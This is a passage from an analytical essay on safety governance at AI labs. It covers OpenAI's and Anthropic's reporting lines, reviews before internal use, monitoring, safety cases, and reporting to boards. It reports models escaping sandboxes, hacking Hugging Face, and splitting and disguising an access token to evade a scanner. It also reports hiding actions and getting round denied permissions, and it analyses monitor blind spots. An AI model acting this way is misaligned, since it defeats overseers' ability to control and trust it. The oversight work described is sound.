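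Heidecke's exit was one of many at OpenAI. Gizmodo lists Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team until May 2024; Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024; and Andrea Vallone, who left a year later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had broken up the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led that team, resigned in the same week as Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* adds Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, who left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose exit became public in August.

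This does not prove that OpenAI wanted weaker safety work. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to launch faster, and one of Axios's sources described the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of underperformers. The turnover matters whatever the motive, because telling a chief research officer to stop using a favourite model takes standing that people usually earn over years. An interim head of safety in the first month of a new structure has less standing than Heidecke had after two years in the post.

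### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025, the company advertised for someone to lead the technical strategy behind its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and the post still existed when Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* covered the July reorganization.

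The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and on 18 August added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

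The two accounts overlap a good deal, and in both, separate leaders handle separate dangers. Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ mostly on whether the remaining arrangement still counts as a team. For accountability, it matters more who combines the leaders' work. On OpenAI's account, that must be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

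Splitting the work by subject has advantages. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that specialists placed with the engineers know the systems better. The arrangement also passed an early test when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra about a week after the reported break-up. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and the pause is weak evidence of how the arrangement would work in calmer times, because the company had just been through a public scandal and had a strong reason to look careful.

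The split looks less suitable for dangers that span subjects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled at hacking and also ignored the limits of their task. A leader for hacking would measure the skill, but misaligned behaviour is not one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed. Someone has to notice that the combination is worse than either alone. Under the old structure, that was plausibly the head of preparedness. Now it depends on Jain noticing the combination or the SAG asking about it.

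### OpenAI since August

OpenAI does not seem to have announced any further change to these reporting lines by early December 2026. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without the word "interim", but that may have been shorthand. Glaese, an executive responsible for both research and safety, has become one of the public voices on the safety rules that limit research. At an August briefing, Glaese said that OpenAI's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek.

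OpenAI has strengthened its procedures more visibly than its organizational structure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper describes full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its use, as an aspiration. Such written arguments partly make up for a weak reporting line, because a tester who disagrees has a specific claim to dispute and a later reader can see who was right. They help much less if the author and the reviewer report to the same vice-president.

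Staff who wanted to take a concern above Chen would at least find expertise on the board. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the SSC, which Zico Kolter chairs. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) instead urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the SAG. That would strengthen the SAG's advice, but the group would still depend on evidence from staff who report to research.

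### Who holds Anthropic's RSO post

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still appears to be Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* lists him as RSO and a co-founder. The page is undated, but Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor by early December 2026. The previous RSO, Sam McCandlish, was also a co-founder and a researcher, so the post has never gone to someone from outside the research leadership.

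It is less certain whether Kaplan runs research day to day, since a chief science officer may set the direction while others manage each training run. But his work includes research on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power, and on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train its models. He is therefore checking a programme that rests partly on his own ideas. Mowshowitz, in the blog review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February 2026 policy as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT each a chance to object to big advances in capability. If so, Kaplan can object as chief science officer while overseeing the rules in his other role.

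The conflict was easiest to see when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This position is defensible, and many people at Anthropic presumably share it, but it is also what one would expect a research leader to argue when competing with other companies. A separate RSO might have reached the same view, and outsiders could have given it more weight.

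The arrangement has a good defence. A safety officer needs protection from the people they check and little to gain from a favourable answer. As a founder, Kaplan has an unusual amount of protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as letting the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with employees, overrule the LTBT. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that there are seven founders and that public shareholders will have no voice in running the company. Nobody can easily sack a founder for blocking a model, whereas an ordinary head of safety might worry about losing their job for doing so.

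The arrangement does badly on the second count. Kaplan gains money and scientific reputation when Anthropic succeeds, and he belongs to the small group that can outvote the body meant to supervise it. The protection also depends on who the RSO is. If Anthropic later gave the post to a mid-level manager who reported to the chief science officer, that person would have a conflict of interest without Kaplan's security. Most of the benefit would remain if the RSO had no research duties and the chief executive could remove them only with the trust's agreement.

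### Uber's self-driving unit

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road. It said Uber's poor risk assessment procedures and weak supervision of operators contributed to the crash, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture.

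The investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan when the crash happened. Its developers had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own system was driving. They had also added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid needless stops, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Each change made testing smoother or cheaper, but nobody was specifically responsible for assessing their combined effect.

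This case offers little guidance on where safety staff should report, because Uber's unit had hardly any, while OpenAI has had large safety teams for years. The two companies are more alike in how they treated tests. OpenAI admitted that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations, and that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In its later experiments, models could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the setup of the public ChatGPT. At both companies, the people running tests had fewer protections than customers would have had. To correct that, a safety department of either kind would need authority over tests as well as launches.

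### Columbia and independent technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA engineers knew about the strike while the shuttle was in orbit and tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove it was safe. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were mostly passive.

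The board's explanation centred on money and rank. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety organisation, which could not do detailed analysis independently, so cost and schedule pressure could influence safety staff without anyone intending it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

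Changing the reporting line alone failed at NASA. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, and NASA did so. The Columbia investigators later found that the head of that office lacked direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that this work still relied on programmes and space centres for funding.

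Columbia fits the AI companies best of the three cases. A head of research who funds the safety team and allocates its computing power is in much the same position as the shuttle programme. When staff already use a model every day, the burden of proof can shift in the same way to the tester, who has to show why they should lose access to it.

The remedy is harder to copy because AI companies have far fewer settled standards. NASA had thousands of written requirements, so an authority could control them and refuse waivers. OpenAI's central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, and an authority applying that test would mostly be exercising judgement. It would first need to write more precise rules, such as a minimum rate at which monitors must catch planted sabotage.

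### Boeing's reporting lines after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business leaders of each aircraft programme. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing had them report instead to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation with a reporting line to a new board committee on aerospace safety.

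Boeing's old reporting lines appear to have mattered. The US House transportation committee, which investigated the 737 MAX crashes, cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf. About two in five respondents reported undue pressure. These employees had the formal authority to object, but many evidently felt uncomfortable using it.

The results of the reform are mixed. An expert panel set up under an act of Congress reported in early 2024 that Boeing's restructuring of the unit containing those employees had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the order of furloughs. The panel also found a gap between what senior management believed about safety culture and what other staff experienced. The loss of a fuselage panel from an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024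 is weaker evidence against the reform, because it came from failures in factory work, not from engineers' designs.

The Boeing case does not support Chen, even though OpenAI's safety staff already work under a technical leader, as Boeing's engineers did after they were moved away from commercial managers. Boeing's chief engineer was a counterweight to the people selling aircraft. At an AI company, much of the pressure comes from researchers, who want the new model for their own experiments and get credit for its abilities. The head of research is closer to a Boeing programme manager and chief engineer combined, so copying Boeing would mean finding a second technical leader with no programme to deliver.

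### Separating the builders from the judges

These cases suggest that the people who build safeguards should stay in research, while a smaller group outside research judges the safeguards. At OpenAI, Glaese could keep the teams that train models to behave well and the teams that build monitors. The group that decides whether the evidence meets the framework's standard would report to the chief executive and could send written disagreements directly to the SSC. Given what happened at NASA, its budget, including computing power for its own tests, should come from outside research. Given what the panel found at Boeing, the head of research should have no say over its members' pay or the removal of its leader.

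Good researchers might see joining a separate safety group as a career dead end, and a small group would still have to borrow some tests from the people it checks. Companies could reduce both problems by rotating staff through the group for a year or two, although people who expect to return to research may be too lenient with their future boss. A company with fifty employees probably could not staff such a group and would need outside evaluators instead.

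The large American companies will soon have to make a similar decision. In September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company will empower an internal team to check whether its controls and monitoring work, and that a board committee will receive the team's reports. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the teams by 31 December 2026, and the committees are to meet by the end of January. If OpenAI places its team under Glaese, the team will be checking controls that colleagues in the same department built. If the team's leader answers to the board committee for budget and appointment, OpenAI will have restored much of the separation it gave up in July.

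## The review before employees may use a new model

The pre-use review is the safety check that a model must pass before employees may use it for practical work. Reviewers considering a public release can usually draw on weeks of staff experience with the model, including what went wrong. The pre-use review comes before that experience, so reviewers have to rely on tests and on what they know about earlier models. Refusing a model is also easiest at this point, since nobody depends on it yet.

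### The evidence that reviewers receive

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. The company's August Risk Report split the estimate further. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic multiplies the probability of misaligned behaviour by the harm expected if it occurs, and then by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi objects that this is an accounting identity, true by definition and not obviously useful. The objection is fair, since the company states its conclusions in words such as "low" rather than in numbers. But the formula is a good way to sort the evidence, because each kind of test mainly informs one of its terms.

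Reviewers use capability tests to help estimate how much harm a model could do. They need to know how well it can hack, do AI research, and hide what it is doing. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could reason without writing the reasoning down, keep a secret, act carefully and decisively, or underperform on purpose. A model that did all of these well could make the rest of the evidence misleading. Anthropic concedes in the August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities.

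Alignment tests help reviewers estimate how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists the failures the company looks for in its GPT-6.2 models, including getting round explicit refusals, hiding obstacles from the user, destroying data, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one OpenAI study, however, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. So the tests seem fairly good for judging which of two models is safer, but much worse for estimating how often either will misbehave.

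The monitoring plan addresses harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring at OpenAI: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, automated investigations, and finally human review. Anthropic has given more detail about coverage. thezvi reports that one monitor reads all output from the most common coding agents, while another checks a 25% sample of the steps in which those agents might do something with real consequences. The rate is 0.2% for some other internal traffic. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week by hand.

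A reviewer should ask what a monitoring plan would miss. In Anthropic's own tests, a filtering stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. The monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tools, though a model could plan something in those steps. Anthropic discovered that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times only after the events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. A monitoring plan is good evidence only if someone has recently tried to beat it. Anthropic let this be tried by a METR staff member, who found several new weaknesses.

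Reviewers also use experience with earlier models. OpenAI's governance framework lists findings from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents among its sources. Anthropic calls the underlying reasoning a continuity argument: if previous models made in much the same way had no dangerous hidden goals, the next one probably has none either. This argument is weaker when a new model is much more capable than its predecessors, which is also when review is most needed. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

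### Who examines the evidence, and what they can decide

Under OpenAI's November 2026 wording, decisions on a model's readiness "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so a review could take place entirely within teams that report to the chief research officer. thezvi reports that Anthropic's review before internal use consisted mostly of discussions among "key stakeholders". That term could include the head of research, who asks for the model, as easily as someone whose job is to object.

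The possible outcomes are broadly the same everywhere:

- **Refuse.** The model goes back for more training or better safeguards. Neither company seems to have announced an outright refusal at this stage.
- **Limit access.** A small group uses the model, or staff use it only in well-controlled settings. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra after its alignment tests.
- **Approve with conditions.** Staff use the model widely, but only with certain tools, logs or time limits.

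Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) suggests what the conditions might be. The institute asked companies whether they gave staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and after an application showing a research need, and whether they kept records of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Both conditions take little effort and would help an investigator reconstruct what happened if a model turned out to be worse than the reviewers thought.

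The record of the review should at least identify the exact version of the model, its permissions, the evidence, the person who approved it and anyone who disagreed. The public sees only parts of this. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a section on the assessment before internal use, with separate parts for the setup, the findings and the limitations. Companies are most likely to leave out disagreement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's review of the August Risk Report disclosed that senior staff had argued for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that, though publishing the staff's arguments would be even more useful.

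### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is supposed to explain why a model's test results show that it is safe enough to use, which a list of passed tests does not do. Its author starts with the conclusion, for example that 500 engineers can safely use a model on the company's code, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each one. A critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of saying that the whole plan feels risky.

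OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company wrote that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. It also said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By November it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepted that this would slow releases, as IT之家 reported. Such evidence helps the pre-use review a good deal, because reviewers already have weeks of material when the model is ready.

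The claims that Apollo Research agreed in November to test at OpenAI give a sense of what a case might contain. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four of them:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

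A pre-use review cannot support the claim about internal use, because employees have not used the model yet. The company has to approve the model on the other three claims, then collect evidence for this one during use. That is a good reason to make the first approval temporary and to keep the first group of users small enough that a mistake would do little harm.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

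Anthropic's Mythos Preview appears to have entered internal use on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour alignment review that came before the model's broader internal use as an agent.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. It also acknowledged that long tasks on connected systems, which had worried it most, were hard to test in a short time. Anthropic's April update describes a model that sometimes took unwanted actions to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions that in rare cases actively hid what they were doing.

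More testers could not have solved this problem within 24 hours. A company can run many short tests at once, but testing a model on a three-day task still takes three days. OpenAI had the same trouble with the long-running model that posted its results on GitHub. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company explains that the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. In another task, after a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. Each step could look harmless on its own, so tests that judge single actions would have passed the model.

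The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before use cannot be the "center of gravity" for control, and that companies should rely more on staged use, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These two cases support that conclusion, which makes it more important to limit the first stage. By April, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview across research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic. A one-day review is reasonable for a pilot with a few dozen users, but rather short for a model with these powers.

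Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at the model's level of ability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

### The process in the August 2026 Risk Report

Section 2.18 of Anthropic's August Risk Report covers the review before internal deployment. The most capable model reviewed was one Anthropic calls Model 2. As a precaution, the company first deployed it internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. This improves on what is known of the February process because the people deciding on wider use could look at what the model had done in practice.

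The review still had two weaknesses. It had a "much shorter duration" than the company's other risk assessments, which Anthropic attributed to practical necessity, and its evidence came mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, versions of the model saved earlier in training. thezvi points out that the order could be backwards, because if internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should come before that use spreads. He also accepts that it is hard to see an easy fix for the checkpoint problem.

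Which checkpoint is tested deserves more attention than how long the review lasts. Suppose testers examine a version from three weeks before training ends, and the last three weeks make the model much more persistent. The reviewers would then approve a model that nobody has tested. A company could at least rerun the few most important tests on the final version and make wider access depend on the results.

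### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was the company's most capable model on 15 July, the last date the Risk Report covers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's view that Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and worse in some areas.

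Model 2 was modestly better in general but clearly better at the internal work that shapes future Claude models, where a hidden fault would do the most damage. One Anthropic test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems its researchers have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would represent a model able to replace its research staff.

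thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks, or may consider it too dangerous or too useful to competitors to release. Any of these would be a sensible reason. But a model that stays inside never reaches the release review, so its pre-use review is the only time that anyone must approve it before the risk begins. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly make up for this. The August report came out about a month after its coverage date, however, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had not used its power to request an external review. For an internal-only model, it would make sense to repeat the review on a fixed schedule, as if each renewal were a launch.

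### What Anthropic's release pause changes

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

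The pause does not stop employees from using new models, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's newest models may therefore spend longer in the position of Model 2. However, starting training later works against this, because it also delays the next generation's arrival inside the company.

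Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, the most sensitive use. That is long enough to finish tasks lasting several days, which was not possible in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The wait will improve the company's understanding of the model only if the company studies the model during that time. It is unclear whether staff may use the model for other work during the wait, or who could shorten it under pressure.

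Anthropic will at least have more people to do the testing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after earlier moving dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Amodei also wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before internal deployment and let regulators block it. Without such a law, Anthropic can change the 14 days whenever it likes.

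### Apollo Research's two proposed bodies

The most developed outside proposal for this stage is still the one Stix and colleagues made for Apollo Research in April 2025. They looked at industries that handle dangerous materials, such as pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, before any product reaches the market. Companies there commonly face rules on who may have access and what they must assess first. Stix and colleagues recommended that AI companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would together supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review.

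They also proposed measures for these bodies to enforce. Staff would get different levels of access according to need and perhaps security clearance. Before internal use, a company would test the model for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and write a system card to share with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

OpenAI already has parts of what Apollo proposes. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) resembles the proposed board, and OpenAI's monitoring staff do much of what the proposed team would do. The proposal would mainly add someone whose whole job is internal deployment. At present, a review can be missed because the safety group mostly thinks about releases and the research department thinks of a new model as a tool. A standing team would also notice when someone quietly gave an approved model new permissions. But a new board made up of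 the same executives would add little, and the proposal works best if some members have no stake in the research.

### The objection that reviews slow research

Research leaders have a serious argument against long reviews. A research team may produce a new version of a model every few days, and if each one needed a full review, staff would always be working with old versions. Companies also find faults through early use that tests miss, as the Mythos Preview case suggests, so a long review delays the best evidence of those faults. Companies that take much longer than their rivals may also fall behind. According to Mathur, Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

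How much a review slows research depends on how the company runs it. If reviews overlap, a two-week review leaves staff using models two weeks behind the newest one, but it does not halve the speed of research. The lag is more serious when models help build their successors, because a delay to one generation then delays the next. A bad model also does the most harm in that situation, so the arguments for and against a review both become stronger.

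Reviewers can save time by approving a range of versions and uses and repeating the full process only when something important changes. The length of the review should depend mostly on how much access the model will get. One day may be enough if forty people will use it in a sandbox, but a review could reasonably take several weeks if the model will be allowed to change training code.

### An invented example

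In this invented example, a company has just finished training a model called Heron. The head of research wants 600 employees to use it, and wants Heron to be able to merge its own changes into the code that trains the next model.

| Hours | Who | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Head of research | Requests access and identifies the exact version | The review begins |
| 0–4 | Head of security | Tests the logs and the off switch | Both work |
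| 4–28 | Capability testers | Ask Heron to escape a sandbox 20 times | It escapes 3 times; its predecessor never did |
| 4–52 | Alignment testers | Run 300 long tasks with some permissions denied | It gets round a denial in 6 tasks and never tampers with code or logs |
| 28–52 | Monitoring engineers | Plant 50 acts of sabotage | The monitor catches 44 |
| 52–64 | Head of safety | Writes a short safety case | A reviewer from outside research adds written objections |
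| 64–72 | The chief executive's delegate, from outside research | Hears the head of research and the reviewer | Decides |

The reviewer based the objections on estimates from two test results. Heron worked around a denied permission in 2% of the tasks, and the monitor missed 12% of the planted sabotage. If 600 people each start ten sessions a day, Heron would use a workaround in about 120 of the 6,000 sessions, and the monitor might miss 14 of those. With 40 people, there would be about 8 workarounds in 400 sessions, and the monitor might miss about one.

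If a model never tampers in 300 trials, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of tampering is below about 1%, which is 3 divided by 300. At 6,000 sessions a day, that could still mean as many as 60 attempts a day.

The delegate therefore sets three levels of access:

- **Level 1, approved for 14 days.** Forty volunteers use Heron on copies of the code, with no internet access.
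- **Level 2, postponed.** All 600 employees may use it, and a person approves every change. This needs a second decision after the pilot.
- **Level 3, refused.** Heron may not merge its own changes into training code.

If the pilot produces 5,600 sessions and no tampering, the upper limit on the tampering rate falls from 1% to about 0.05%, which would mean about three attempts a day at full use. This assumes that the monitor would detect tampering and that Heron does not behave better because it is on trial. The head of safety writes both assumptions into the case so that the reviewer can challenge them.

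The approval also lists what would reopen the decision and who must report it. The training lead reports any further training, and the head of security reports any new tool, data source or group of users. The monitoring lead reports if the monitor catches less than 85% of the sabotage planted each week or if Heron ever tries to disable a log. An attempt to disable a log would also trigger the company's rules for halting a model. Without further action, the approval expires after 14 days.

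On day nine, an engineer tries to connect Heron to the company's Slack. The access system blocks it because Slack is not on the approved list, and the request goes to the head of security. Only the part of the safety case about leaking information needs new evidence, so the review takes six hours. The delegate lets Heron read two project channels but not post.

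## What the head of research must tell executives and the board

Once staff start using an experimental model, the people who approved it depend on others to tell them how it behaves. The head of research usually hears early, but the chief executive and directors may hear only what research passes on. The published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic do not name the head of research among those who must report. OpenAI's framework assigns reporting to the staff who run tests and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and Anthropic's rules assign it to subject matter experts, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The head of research's duty to pass on warning signs comes mostly from company law, which for most large American AI companies is Delaware law.

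### Three kinds of report

A regular report goes out on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has happened. A triggered report follows a test result or a newly discovered ability. An urgent report concerns harm that is under way or could begin within hours.

Regular reports to the board are useful even when there are no problems to report. If the board hears only about problems, it cannot tell whether a month without a report had no problems or whether nobody looked for them.

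The table describes good practice. No published rule at OpenAI or Anthropic requires all of it.

| | Regular | Triggered | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Every model in internal use, what it can access, and what has changed | The result, the exact version tested, and the threshold at stake | What the model did and whether it is still doing it |
| Uncertainty | Safeguards that nobody has checked since the last report | How the test could mislead, and what would settle the matter | What nobody knows yet |
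| Options | Changes to access, staffing or computing power | At least one option stricter than the author's choice | Steps already taken, and steps that need permission |
| Recommendation | Approvals to renew, narrow or end | One choice, with the conditions that would reverse it | What the author wants to do in the next few hours |
| Dissent | Open disagreements and how long they have lasted | The objection in the objector's own words | The objector's name; the argument can follow |
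| Recipients | Chief executive monthly; the board's safety committee quarterly | Chief executive and head of safety the same day; the committee before wider use | Chief executive and head of security at once; the committee's chair within a day |

### Regular reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must give the evidence on each model it covers, describe the safeguards and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic started using a covered model internally between reports, the report must also describe how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Few companies require executives to review their own approvals in this way.

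Internal experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate, and promptly send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust normally only receive these documents, but they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. This approval requirement is a real check, although the policy does not specify who judges how heavily the case depends on that argument.

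Anthropic's board also gets a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those the company could not substantiate. This is sensible because directors may learn more from ten unproven complaints about the same team than from one proven breach.

Three to six months between reports is long enough for a company to start using a model internally, rely on it heavily and replace it before the next report. The trust's regular briefings partly fill this gap, but the policy does not set how often they happen.

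OpenAI's commitments are looser. In September 2024, OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of "current and future models" and on monitoring after release, and that the full board would get periodic briefings. It set no interval and did not mention monitoring of internal use. Under OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, the Safety Advisory Group was to help both leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. In the 2025 version, the group advises only leadership, so a director has to know what to ask for, which is difficult when nobody outside the company has heard of the model.

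### Reports triggered by a test result

OpenAI's rules are stronger here. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to include in the Capabilities Report anything that affects how to interpret the test results, and to list notable limitations in the Safeguards Report. The SAG must give leadership its recommendation and the reasons for it. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework adds a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions helps a chief executive a good deal because it establishes in advance what should reopen the decision.

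The framework is weaker on presenting options. The SAG is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a reasonable way to choose a recommendation, but as a result the chief executive may never see a written case for stopping altogether. The report should describe the strictest serious option even if the author rejects it.

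Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses misalignment or automated-research risks well above those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no shorter deadline for telling the board.

The wording of a finding also matters. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It could have written, just as truthfully, that it had no proof of Critical ability, but a busy reader would probably have taken that as permission to carry on.

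The invented model Heron, which 40 volunteers began testing under a 14-day approval, can illustrate a complete report. The approval requires the monitoring lead to report if the monitor catches less than 85% of the sabotage that engineers plant each week. At the end of the first week, the report to the chief executive's delegate reads roughly as follows:

- **Finding.** The monitor caught 41 of 50 planted acts, or 82%. Before the pilot it caught 44.
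- **Uncertainty.** A monitor that still catches 88% on average would do this badly about one week in seven by chance.
- **Options.** Continue while engineers plant 200 more acts overnight; cut the pilot to ten users; or suspend it.
- **Recommendation.** The head of research would continue. Heron gets round a denied permission about eight times a day, so the monitor might now miss 1.4 of these instead of one, and Heron has never tampered with code or logs.
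- **Dissent.** The monitoring lead would suspend the pilot. Five of the nine missed acts looked like routine file clean-up, which suggests a blind spot and not bad luck.

Only the last item shows the delegate that the innocent explanation for the small dip fits the total but not the pattern. Knowing this, the delegate may well decide to suspend the pilot for a night.

### Urgent reports

OpenAI's framework lets the SAG fast-track a report in urgent cases. OpenAI also has an incident response plan for judging an incident's severity and deciding which internal teams to notify. As publicly described, neither procedure requires anyone to tell the SSC. Alerts from automated monitors follow separate rules, which matter mostly for deciding when to halt a model.

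Anthropic's policy requires prompt notice to the board about a problem only when a staff report of noncompliance is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. But a model can do something alarming without any employee breaking the policy. Investigations also take time, so a board that is told only after a report is substantiated may learn of the problem weeks late.

An urgent report should go out before its author understands the problem, and it needs only two sentences and a phone number. Research leaders may worry that early warnings will cause panic or make them look incompetent if they prove false. A committee chair who receives ten warnings a month will also stop paying attention, so a short list of triggers would help keep the number down. It might include harm to anyone outside the company, a model switching off a safeguard, and an executive overruling a written request to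 stop. Other problems could wait for the regular report.

### Carrying disagreement upward

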